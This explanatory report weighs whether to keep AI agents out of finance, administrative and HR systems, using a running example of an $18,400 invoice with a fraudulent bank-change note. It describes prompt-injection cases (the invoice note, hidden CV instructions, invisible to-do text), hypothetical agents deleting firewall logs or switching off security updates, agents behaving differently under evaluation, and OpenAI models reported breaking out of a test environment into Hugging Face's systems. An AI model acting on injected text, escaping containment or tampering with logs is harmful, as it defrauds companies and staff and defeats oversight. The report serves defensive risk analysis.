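# Keeping AI agents out of finance, administrative and HR systems: the arguments, the criteria and the costs

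## AI agents and the three kinds of business system

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps in other systems, without a person directing each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and automate office work, and some now connect them to the software that runs the business, including finance systems, administrative consoles and HR platforms. A finance system records what a company owes and sends its payments. An administrative console lets staff manage accounts, permissions, servers or security settings. An HR platform holds staff records and often feeds the payroll. All three are high-stakes systems, meaning that one wrong action can do serious or lasting harm.

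Opinions differ on how far to let agents into such systems. Security agencies in five countries advise companies to restrict agents to low-risk tasks, some practitioners would admit them in stages, and others would deploy them now under ordinary business controls. Exclusion, the strictest option, means giving an agent no credentials and no other route into a system, rather than limiting what it may do there.

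### Agents, chatbots and scripts

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares definitions from two companies. OpenAI's covers systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's requires that the model direct its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's is more useful for judging access because it depends on whether the model chooses the next step.

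Suppose a packaging supplier emails an invoice for $18,400, with a note near the bottom that it has changed banks and has a new account number. If a clerk pastes the invoice into a chatbot, the chatbot returns text, such as a summary or a draft reply, and nothing in the finance system changes until the clerk changes it. A fixed script reads the total from its usual place, compares it with the purchase order and posts the invoice if the two match. It ignores the note about the bank because no programmer wrote a rule for it. An agent can act on the note. It might look up the supplier's record, flag the mismatch, email the supplier to ask about it, or overwrite the old account number with the new one, and nobody can be certain beforehand which it will do.

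Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a design in between, which it calls a workflow. A language model does some of the work, but program code fixes the order of the steps. A workflow might use a model to read the total off a badly scanned invoice and leave everything else to code. Hostile text in the scan could produce a wrong total, but it could not change a bank account, because the code contains no step for that. Some of Anthropic's customers call both designs agents, so a buyer can't tell much from a product's name and has to ask whether code or the model chooses the next step.

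*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent runs. A host program gives the model a list of tools with a description of each, and the model writes a structured request to use one. The host executes that request with whatever credentials it holds and returns the result as text, on which the model bases its next request. So the model never accesses the ledger directly, and engineers can build the host to refuse a request. But the supplier's email also comes back as a tool result, in the same input as the clerk's instructions, and nothing in the format guarantees the model will treat the two differently.

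### Three ways in

An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request to another program's interface (the API). Anyone who holds the key can use it. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a request from the intended agent and a request from a hijacked one look identical to the program receiving them. OAuth, the common standard for delegated access, provides tokens with narrower permissions, but an ordinary OAuth permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose.

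A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Companies used these accounts for backups and nightly exports long before language models. If an account had more permissions than the job needed, the extra ones mostly went unused, because a stable program repeats the same few operations. An AI agent chooses its operations as it works, so it could use any permission the account has.

The Cloud Security Alliance reported in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) that 52% of the organisations surveyed gave agents workload identities (credentials tied to a running program), 43% used shared service accounts and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. It also found that 74% said agents often receive more access than necessary. The survey had 228 respondents, and Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid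 for it and helped write the questions, so the figures are a rough indication at best. In another vendor-commissioned survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 44% were using or planning to use static API keys for agents, and 43% a plain username and password.

The remaining route is a browser in which an employee is already logged in. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* is an extension that reads pages, clicks, types and fills in forms on sites where the user is logged in. Anthropic promotes it for internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals that have no other connection to Claude. It announced in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that the extension can act without approval for each step, with an automatic safety check on each one. OpenAI, in *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, likewise directs users to a Chrome extension when a task needs their signed-in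 session. OpenAI says the extension's permissions may include reading and changing all the user's data on all websites.

A finance department can refuse every request for an API key and still have an agent in its ledger if a clerk installs a browser extension. Administrators can block extensions or restrict them to approved sites, but they have to know that they need to. Employees' unapproved use of AI tools is often called shadow AI.

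### Four terms

Prompt injection is text placed in a page, email or file that an agent reads and follows as if its user had written it. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives the example of a to-do list with invisible text that tells Claude to retrieve the user's bank statements and share them in the document. Anthropic considers the risk low but not zero.

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. An engineer can list those permissions in advance for a script, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, asks industry how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict the actions an agent will need to take.

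Segregation of duties means that no single person or program can both start and approve a sensitive transaction, so the clerk who enters a supplier does not also release its payments. Palacio, a county IT analyst, applies this rule to agents in the column *Why Agentic AI Needs Controls* and says that no agent should set its own objectives, approve its own actions or validate its own outputs.

A confused deputy is a trusted program with wide permissions that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to make the agent alter contracts and approve payments,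 which the audit log records as the actions of a trusted agent.

Prompt injection often causes the confused deputy problem. Whoever wrote the line about the new bank account may have no access to the company's supplier file, but the agent does. If the agent acts on the line, the writer has in effect used the clerk's authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a failure of authorization. They conclude that a model's output should be an input to the decision about whether an action may proceed, but never the decision itself.

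### What one wrong action can do

In a finance system, the obvious harm is a payment sent to the wrong account or sent twice. The company then has to ask for the money back from someone who may have moved it. A wrong change to a supplier's bank details is harder to notice and can cost more. The next genuine invoice matches a genuine purchase order and an honest manager approves it, but the payment goes to whoever controls the new account. Later payments go there too, until the supplier complains. Payment controls may not catch the error, because everything about each payment is correct except its destination.

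The same kind of loss can happen on an HR platform if an agent changes the bank details on an employee's record and the salary goes elsewhere on payday. The sum is usually smaller, but the employee who loses it may have rent due. The exposure of personal data has no close parallel in finance. It can't be undone, and it can happen before an agent changes anything. Claude in Chrome takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and whatever is visible there becomes part of the conversation, so opening a personnel file in one of those tabs discloses it to another system. Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension on work accounts with sensitive company data or on sites that contain other people's personal information. Most HR platforms fit at least one of those descriptions.

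An agent in an HR platform can also make or influence a decision about someone's job, such as rejecting an applicant or marking an employee for dismissal. A manager can reverse the entry, but by then the applicant may have taken another job, and may never learn of the mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners work through scenarios in procurement, customer support and IT maintenance but none in HR, so there is less guidance on HR systems than on the others.

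A single action by an agent can do the most damage in the administrative console. An agent that creates a new administrator leaves behind an account that keeps working after someone revokes the agent's own key. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, and the evidence is lost. An agent might also disable a safeguard without an attacker's involvement. If its goal is to maximise a server's uptime, it might switch off security updates because they force reboots.

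Actions in an administrative console differ in kind from a bad payment because they can change other controls. Payment limits, approver roles and alerts cap the damage that an agent can do in a finance system, but these are all settings. Someone with enough access to the right console can add an account to the group of approvers, raise the agent's own permissions, or turn off an alert.

Some consoles are narrower than this suggests. A role that resets passwords for one department gives far less power than control of the whole company, though a reset password can still give access to a lot. A company can also keep copies of its logs where no console user can reach them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and prohibiting them from modifying their own privileges. Finance and HR platforms also have settings pages that define who may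 approve what, and an agent with access to those pages has some of the same powers as an agent with access to a console.

### Five levels of access

A business can choose a position between excluding agents and giving them full autonomy. The table shows how the $18,400 invoice, with its line about a new bank account, would be handled at five levels of access.

| Level of access | What happens to the invoice | What a wrong step by the agent can cause |
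|---|---|---|
| None | The clerk opens the email, checks the purchase order, phones the supplier about the bank change and enters everything by hand. | Nothing in the finance system |
| Read-only | The agent looks up the purchase order and the supplier's record, and reports that the total matches and the bank account does not. The clerk does the rest. | A misleading report, or a leak of what the agent read |
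| Drafting for a person to enter | The agent writes out the ledger entry and the proposed change of account. The clerk types them in, or declines to. | A bad draft, which does harm if the clerk copies it |
| Acting after approval | The agent prepares the entry, the change of account and the payment inside the finance system. Each waits until the clerk accepts or rejects it. | A false record or a wrong payment, if the clerk accepts it |
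| Acting alone | The agent matches the invoice, updates the account and releases the money. The clerk can read the log afterwards. | $18,400 in the wrong account, and later payments after it |

Read-only access is only partly safe. Surapani and colleagues list as a threat an agent that combines permitted reading with a tool for sending. An agent that can read the supplier file and send email has both capabilities.

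Drafting and acting after approval can look the same to the clerk, who accepts or rejects a proposal in both cases. But a drafting agent has no credentials to write to the finance system, so a fault in its software cannot post a payment. An agent that acts after approval does have those credentials, and an approval gate makes each action wait until a person accepts or rejects it. If the gate fails, or if the clerk has accepted two hundred proposals that day and stopped reading them, the agent is in practice acting alone.

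*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) lists the prevention of meaningless approvals as an open design question. Its scale also has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts that scale and calls for stricter governance at each higher level. The scale measures how independently an agent works, which is separate from what it can access. An agent that searches the ledger overnight for duplicate invoices, unsupervised, is near the top of the scale even though it has read-only access. Access is the better guide to the damage an agent could do inside a high-stakes system, because it determines what the agent can change, however independently it works.

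A company can also set the level for each action separately. It might let an agent match small invoices alone, require approval for larger ones, and deny it any access to bank details. Staged access means moving an agent up the levels as evidence of safe operation accumulates.

### A company's own agents and other people's

Everything so far concerns a company's own agents inside its own systems. The company, or a supplier under contract to it, chooses the model, issues the credentials, decides which tools the agent has and keeps the logs. People often conflate this with the case where a customer's or an outsider's agent logs in. For example, a bank's customer might ask an assistant to pay a bill through the bank's website, using an assistant that the bank did not choose or configure.

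A company may see little evidence that an AI agent is using its system, as OpenAI's cloud browser shows. Notebookcheck reports that since 25 August 2026 the browser, which runs on a remote machine, has been able to work on sites that require a login. When the agent reaches the login page, it stops and shows a form where the user enters the username, password and, if the site asks for one, a two-factor code. The logged-in session stays on a computer at OpenAI. To a bank, this looks like a customer logging in with the correct password and, if required, the correct code.

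A company can keep out its own agents by withholding credentials and blocking access through a browser. To keep out other people's agents, it has to detect software that is using a real customer's credentials, then block it or redirect it to an interface built for agents. Least privilege is also harder to apply to these agents, because they have all of the customer's permissions. Booth and colleagues limit their project to agents within an enterprise, where greater control and visibility are possible, and leave "external agents from untrusted sources" for later. Surapani and colleagues list unresolved questions about agents that operate across organisations, including who may vouch for an agent, how quickly partners learn that its authority has been withdrawn, and whose evidence is used to assign liability when it causes harm.

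An outside agent can gain an employee's permissions when the employee logs in to the company's payroll portal through an assistant on a remote machine. The agent can then do whatever that employee can do, although the employer did not configure it and may have no log of what it did.

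## The case for keeping agents out until controls mature

People who would keep agents out of high-stakes systems for now seldom set out their argument in full. It has four premises:

1. An agent does not reliably separate its user's instructions from the other text it reads.
2. In a finance system, an administrative console or an HR platform, one error can do lasting harm.
3. Methods for testing agents are too immature to show how often a given agent will fail.
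4. A company can reverse a decision to wait, but often cannot reverse a serious breach.

No single premise is enough to support the conclusion. A company could tolerate an easily fooled agent if its errors did little harm, or let one into the payment run if its failure rate in trustworthy tests were low enough. If waiting did as much damage as a breach, the company would have two bad options. The argument could still hold if prompt injection were solved, because agents also make mistakes when no one is attacking them.

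### Instructions and data

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which explains why agents are so easy to fool. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a user's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict each token (a word or part of one) from all the text they receive, without separating instructions from data. Developers can label some of the text as data, train the model to favour instructions, or scan for attacks, but David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction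 that the technology doesn't have. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

In his example, an employer's recruitment system uses a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and a candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The hidden line may get the candidate an interview even though they have no account on the system.

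David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the system "may not be a good use case for LLMs". He doesn't say which systems those are, but he suggests picturing the worst case by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. For the agent handling the $18,400 invoice, that would mean whoever wrote the email could edit the supplier file.

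Prompt injection justifies exclusion only if it works often enough against the agent the company would actually use and nothing outside the model would stop the resulting action. David C himself recommends safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do. He also endorses a rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. Under this rule, an agent reading a supplier's email could not change bank details. The risk of injection is a reason not to combine outside text with powerful tools, but it is a weaker reason to exclude an agent that sees only records the company's own staff have written.

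### Lasting harm

Some actions cause more lasting harm than others. An accountant can correct a wrong ledger entry, but nobody can recall a leaked personnel file. The risk of lasting harm therefore justifies keeping agents away from certain actions, but it justifies closing a whole system to them only if the company can't reliably separate the dangerous actions from the rest.

There is some reason to doubt that companies can control agents in finance, administrative and HR systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners observe that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, such as by letting a calendar bot read everybody's meetings. They also describe a case in which several agents share the work of approving payments or updating records. One agent plans, another retrieves the data and a third acts, each with its own partial log, so when something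 goes wrong the company struggles to establish which of them caused the error. Until it does, it can't be sure that the error won't happen again.

### Testing, and the price of waiting

The agencies consider reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible" because test results can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios, and only partly capture real conditions. An agent may also act differently when given the same prompt twice, and may behave differently when it is being evaluated.

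An agent that nobody can test might still be safe, so the lack of adequate tests does not show that agents are dangerous. The uncertainty matters only if the plausible failure rates include both some the company could accept and some it could not. Suppose an agent saves $4,000 a month in staff time, and a diverted run of supplier payments would cost $400,000. The agent is worth having only if the chance of that loss in a given month is below 1%, since 1% of $400,000 is $4,000. At 0.1%, the expected loss is $400 a month and the company should go ahead, but at 5% it is $20,000 and the company should not. If the company's tests cannot distinguish 0.1% from 5%, it doesn't know which decision is right.

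Waiting a year would cost this company $48,000 in lost savings, a figure it knows in advance, and it can end the wait at any time. Connecting the agent would cost nothing in most months but $400,000 in a bad one. Waiting is worthwhile only if the company knows more or has better controls by the end of the year. Waiting also costs more if frustrated employees turn to unapproved tools.

The company's calculation also leaves out people who would bear the loss without sharing in the savings. An employee whose disciplinary record leaks, for example, does not benefit from the hours the HR department saved. The calculation therefore understates the case for keeping agents out of HR systems for now.

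### The six agencies' guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency, supported this position in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, released on 1 May 2026. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering alternatives, such as scrapping a low-value process instead of automating it. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they write, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

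Although the agencies don't explicitly close finance or HR systems to agents, their advice has that effect for most purposes, because staff records and suppliers' bank details are sensitive data and releasing a payment is not a low-risk task. CISA's emailed notice announcing the guidance (CISA, 2026) is milder, since its summary repeats the warning about broad access but omits the limit to low-risk tasks.

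The agencies' main example in finance is the procurement agent used earlier to illustrate a confused deputy. The organisation sets it up to handle purchase approvals and vendor correspondence on its own, gives it broad access to avoid friction, and checks its permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs without checking them. An attacker then compromises a tool that the organisation had considered low-risk, and through it inherits all the agent's permissions. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off and the logs look legitimate, so the organisation is slow to notice.

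A more careful organisation could have avoided most of what happens in the story by withholding the power to approve payments, reviewing permissions regularly and vetting the minor tool. The story is therefore as good an argument for tighter permissions as for exclusion. Supporters of exclusion can answer that real companies are no more careful than the imaginary one. The Cloud Security Alliance's vendor-funded survey, which found that excessive access was common, gives them some support.

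The agencies' advice to restrict agents to low-risk tasks is also in tension with the controls they specify for dangerous ones. They say moderate-stakes actions should require approval from several agents, and high-stakes actions should require a person's approval as well. Privileged actions should require just-in-time credentials, which a system issues when the agent needs them instead of leaving them in place.

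The agencies probably gave both pieces of advice because they were writing for two audiences. They note at the start that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some of their readers already use agents for more than low-risk tasks and need to know how to limit the damage. The approvals alone could be a safety net for low-risk work, since an agent with a harmless task may still propose a harmful step, such as deleting a critical record while tidying a folder, and the agencies do want to stop agents from moving into riskier work. But a company would arrange credentials for privileged actions only if it expected its agent to perform some. The agencies also recommend expanding access in phases, so a company that wants agents in its payment system behind an approval gate can cite the same document as a company that wants to keep them out.

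### Gartner's advice on AI browsers

In December 2025, three analysts at the research firm Gartner advised companies to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future. According to Thurrott's *Gartner: All AI Browsers Should be Blocked for Foreseeable Future*, the analysts defined an AI browser as one with a sidebar that can summarise the page on screen and an agent that can complete tasks on websites, including those that require a login.

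Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that Gartner's analysts had several reasons besides prompt injection for recommending a pause. An agent might reason badly and book the wrong flight, or enter an employee's password on a phishing site. Company data would go to the vendor's cloud for processing, and the default settings favoured convenience over security. The analysts also worried that employees would have the browser complete their cybersecurity training for them.

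The advice came with conditions. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* reports that a company could reduce the risk by assessing whether the security of the AI service behind a browser was acceptable. If it was, the company should still teach employees that anything they view might go to that service, and not to have highly sensitive data open in the active tab while using the AI features. Companies with little tolerance for risk might need to keep the block for longer.

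Several people in the security industry doubted that this would work. Will Tran of Spin.AI told TechNewsWorld that vendors won't let customers audit a model's internal workings or its training data. Akhil Verghese, who runs an AI consultancy, pointed out that the terms of service may change after the assessment. Javvad Malik of the training company KnowBe4 objected to the ban itself, telling Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans seldom last and that companies should assess the risks of the specific AI services behind these browsers. But if Tran is right, Malik's alternative would face the same problem, because it depends on the same assessment.

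Gartner does not appear to have revised the advice since, although browsers have changed. Thurrott noted at the time that Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows, already met Gartner's definition, and that Google was adding agent features to Chrome. Extensions now give ordinary browsers similar abilities. A company that followed the advice strictly might have to block the browser it issues to its staff.

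University of Toronto's *AI on autopilot* (2025) advises staff and students to avoid agentic browsers "for now" when handling confidential information, including financial accounts, student records and non-public information about colleagues. Because this rule is based on the type of data, it keeps agents out of roughly the right places whatever the browser, and it stays useful longer than a rule about specific products. But it relies on everyone remembering it, so a company would do better to enforce it by restricting the sites on which an agent can run.

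### Employers and software makers

Financial News' *AI Freely Controls Computers* (2026) reported in February that three South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, had told employees not to use the AI agent OpenClaw at work. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on a user's own computer, where it can read files and control the mouse and keyboard. Kakao said it was protecting its information assets. According to Bizhankook, the companies had concluded that existing security systems could not adequately control an agent with access to internal corporate systems.

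A month later, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, were warned not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

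It is unclear whether Meta banned OpenClaw across the company. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) lists Meta among the companies that banned the agent. But in the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, one Meta executive said he had told his own team to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs.

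Experts shared the employers' concerns. Gartner called OpenClaw's risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default", according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026). In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, Sophos considered it safe only in a disposable sandbox with no sensitive data.

Still, these bans cover software that employees install for themselves, so they provide little evidence about an agent that a finance department has chosen, configured and given a narrow role. Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open source AI OpenClaw* reports that Kakao has connected PlayMCP, its public platform for AI tools, to OpenClaw, so the company's objection did not extend to every use of the agent.

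Many large companies keep their accounts, purchasing and payroll in products from the German software company SAP. The April 2026 version of SAP's API policy prohibits connecting its interfaces to AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through routes that SAP endorses (SAP, 2026). This prohibition can apply to a customer's own agent working on the customer's own ledger. The policy also forbids customers to get around the rule with proxies or gateways, and SAP reserves the right to suspend access.

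SAP justifies its policy partly on security and partly on load. Its architect Christof Momm told a customer webinar, summarised in ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), that agents with too little context resort to trial and error and multiply their calls. In some products SAP had to throttle certain customers to protect the others. By July SAP was enforcing the policy less strictly than it was written. It had put a technical block on only one interface, where it objected to large-scale data extraction, and customers could connect their agents through other suppliers' gateways at their own risk.

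Some analysts see a commercial motive in SAP's policy. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) urges chief information officers to push back, and Gartner's *First Take* (2026) describes the policy as a threat to third-party AI. SAP replied, in an article it sponsored on VentureBeat, that the technical evidence points to a different explanation. Both explanations may be true. SAP's preferred route sends outside agents to SAP's own agents, such as Joule, which then do the work. Because the policy determines whose agents may operate on the ledger, it gives little support to the argument that no agent should.

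### What would count as mature

None of the organisations that want companies to wait has said what would end the wait. The six agencies say that practices, evaluation methods and standards must mature, but not how mature they must be. Gartner would keep the block until companies can manage the risks adequately. Its analysts expected it to take "years, not months" just to understand those risks, and doubted that anyone would eliminate them all. If maturity means that models no longer follow instructions in hostile text, David C's view implies that it may never come.

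The main weakness of this position is the lack of a stated test for when controls are mature. Without one, a cautious company never has to change its mind, whatever the evidence, and a temporary exclusion becomes permanent by default. The exclusion also prevents the company from gathering its own evidence, because an agent that never enters the finance system leaves no record of how it behaves there.

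The history of SQL injection shows why waiting is appealing but difficult. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become central to many websites and few of those sites had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. A company that had waited could have learned from other companies' breaches, and it would have known when to stop waiting because parameterised queries were a recognisable fix. Agents have no comparable fix yet, so a company that waits now would find it harder to know when to stop.

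The best reply for supporters of exclusion is to assess the damage an agent could do instead of testing the model. A company can assume that an attacker has complete control of the agent, list everything the agent's tools and permissions would then allow, and open the system to the agent once the company could bear and undo the worst item on the list. It doesn't need a cure for prompt injection or a trustworthy failure rate. An agent that can edit the supplier file would fail this test, but one that matches invoices to purchase orders and flags mismatches for a clerk, with no access to bank details and no way to send anything out, might pass today.

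This reply sets an end point for keeping agents out, but it also means accepting that some agents could enter some finance systems now. Anyone who still wants the whole system closed to agents has to argue that the company would not keep the agent's permissions within the list. They have in mind a company like the organisation in the procurement scenario, which checked its agent's permissions once and never again.

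## The case for granting access in stages

Supporters of staged access argue that risk depends more on what an agent can do than on which system it works in. An agent that matches invoices to purchase orders and an agent that pays suppliers both work in the finance system, but only the second can send money to the wrong account. Supporters would therefore let an agent read a ledger long before letting it release a payment. They also think a company can learn how an agent behaves in its own systems only by using it there under supervision.

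### Sorting actions by risk

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises companies to sort those actions by whether the agent can write as well as read, whether it sees sensitive data, and whether anyone can undo what it does. An agent can rebook a meeting it put on the wrong day, but it can't take back an email to an outsider. IMDA suggests human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

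In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. For another 30%, such as updates to the chart of accounts (the list of categories in a ledger), it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions.

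Dayos is cautious about permissions, but it is probably too relaxed in classing a password reset as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can lock the account again, but nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime. The user who filed the ticket confirms the agent's proposal, so the impostor would confirm the reset, and a reviewer might not see the case until the next biweekly audit. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licences but doesn't give an error rate.

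Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, limits its agents to drafting. They read clients' tax submissions and company reports and draft a memo on where each client's wealth came from. Staff check the memo and make every decision. IMDA advises against running OpenClaw unmodified in any system that handles sensitive data or financial transactions, so the Singapore approach still keeps some agents out of some systems.

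### Meta's Rule of Two

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, and a company that scores actions one at a time may miss this. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with combinations. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent must satisfy "no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

- **A:** it can "process untrustworthy inputs".
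- **B:** it can "have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- **C:** it can "change state or communicate externally".

Meta says an agent that needs all three in a single session should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

An agent that reads supplier emails and can change bank details has all three properties. Anyone can write to the accounts mailbox (A), the supplier file is a sensitive system (B), and overwriting an account number changes the file's state (C). Under the rule, the agent may not act on its own to process the $18,400 invoice and its note about a new bank account.

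The simplest remedy is to remove C. The agent then reads the email and the supplier file and tells the clerk that the account numbers differ, but it has no tool for editing the file or sending a message. Without B, the agent could answer suppliers' emails but not see the supplier file, so it could do little more than ask for a missing purchase order number. To remove A, the company could let the agent update bank details only from a form that staff complete after phoning the supplier. Meta also suggests limiting an email agent to trusted senders, but that is weak protection here, because a fraudster who has broken into a supplier's mailbox writes from the genuine address.

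The company could instead let the agent keep all three properties and have a clerk approve each change. But the rule is meant to stop hidden instructions, and the note about the new bank account may simply be a lie. A clerk who compares the proposed change with the email will find that they match. Approval protects the company only if the clerk calls the supplier on a phone number already on file. Using one session to read the email and another to edit the file might satisfy the wording of the rule, but the fraudster's account number would still pass from the first session to the second.

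Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that a compliant design can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule also does not depend on an agent's record. An agent that has worked for a year without fault is allowed no more than a new one, so the rule works better as a limit on every stage than as a way to decide when to move to the next.

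### Promotion and rollback

For those decisions, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, recommends progressive deployment. The agent starts with restricted interfaces or in a sandbox, and its operators extend its access and autonomy in phases as they learn its limitations. The agencies recommend continuous evaluation to determine when to expand an agent's scope and when to roll back its autonomy and access after failures, along with automatic triggers that restrict its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

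Suppose a company lets its agent post invoices under $500 without approval, and the agent posts one of them twice. A trigger could restore the approval requirement for every invoice that afternoon, while staff find the cause and look for other duplicates. If the problem is how the agent reads one supplier's invoices, the company might restore its autonomy for all the others. Rollback reduces the harm from giving the agent autonomy too early, provided its errors are recoverable, because it limits future losses but doesn't recover payments already made.

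The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject on 24 July, after OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it uses in deployment to measure the models' full ability in cyber attacks. The Directorate still encouraged organisations to continue adopting AI, and described agentic AI as a potential "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It advised them to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, keep human approval for high-impact actions, and increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

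The Directorate's July advice, which treats low-risk tasks as the place to begin, is looser than the agencies' advice in May, which was to give agents only low-risk tasks. Cyber defence is a hard case for either version, because a defensive agent needs some dangerous permissions to be useful. To contain an attack, it may have to disconnect laptops and disable accounts, and the same permissions would let it lock out the company's staff. A company could first have the agent read alerts, then let it recommend a response, and later allow it to disconnect a single laptop without asking. At every stage, the company could still require a person to disable administrator accounts.

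### What a clean record can prove

Neither document specifies how much evidence is needed before an agent moves to the next stage of access. Suppose an agent drafts entries for 3,000 invoices, a clerk checks them all carefully, and none is wrong. If the agent's true error rate were *p*, and errors were independent, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^3,000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the agent gets fewer than one invoice in a thousand wrong, and a busy accounts department could collect that evidence in weeks. As a rule of thumb, when no errors are found, the highest plausible error rate is 3 divided by the number of trials.

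The same calculation shows that experience alone is a slow way to establish that a disaster is rare. In the earlier example, a company could accept an agent only if the chance of losing $400,000 in a given month was below 1%. To establish that, it would need about 300 months, or 25 years, without such a loss.

The trial also has to resemble the conditions the agent will face later. If nobody attacked the agent during those weeks, its clean record is almost no evidence of how it would respond to an attack, so the company has to send it fraudulent test emails. The agent may also change. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) record a new default model for its browser agent on 29 September 2025 and another on 15 October. A company that tested the agent in early October would have had to repeat at least some tests two weeks later or keep its staff on the older model.

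Supervised use is good evidence about frequent, recoverable mistakes, and it can justify letting an agent post small invoices alone. Rare, very costly mistakes may not appear during supervision, so before an agent releases payments, the company needs a limit on how much it could lose, whatever the agent's record.

### How Anthropic relaxed its own restrictions

Anthropic released its browser agent in stages. According to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, internal testing can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse, so the company needed trusted users to show which protections worked. It began in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers and asked for testers whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It extended access to 10,000 users in September. In November, an update let users approve a plan once and leave Claude to carry it out, and by December the agent was available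 on all paid plans.

The restrictions have loosened since launch, but Claude still asks before certain costly or irreversible actions, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. The table compares the pilot's terms with those on Anthropic's current help page.

| | At launch, August 2025 | Current terms |
|---|---|---|
| Financial sites | Anthropic blocks them | Claude asks permission before it opens them |
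| Investments | Anthropic blocks financial-services sites | Anthropic prohibits stock trading and investment transactions |
| Approval of actions | Claude asks before high-risk actions, and its autonomous mode is experimental | The side panel's default setting lets Claude act alone when an automatic check finds no problem |
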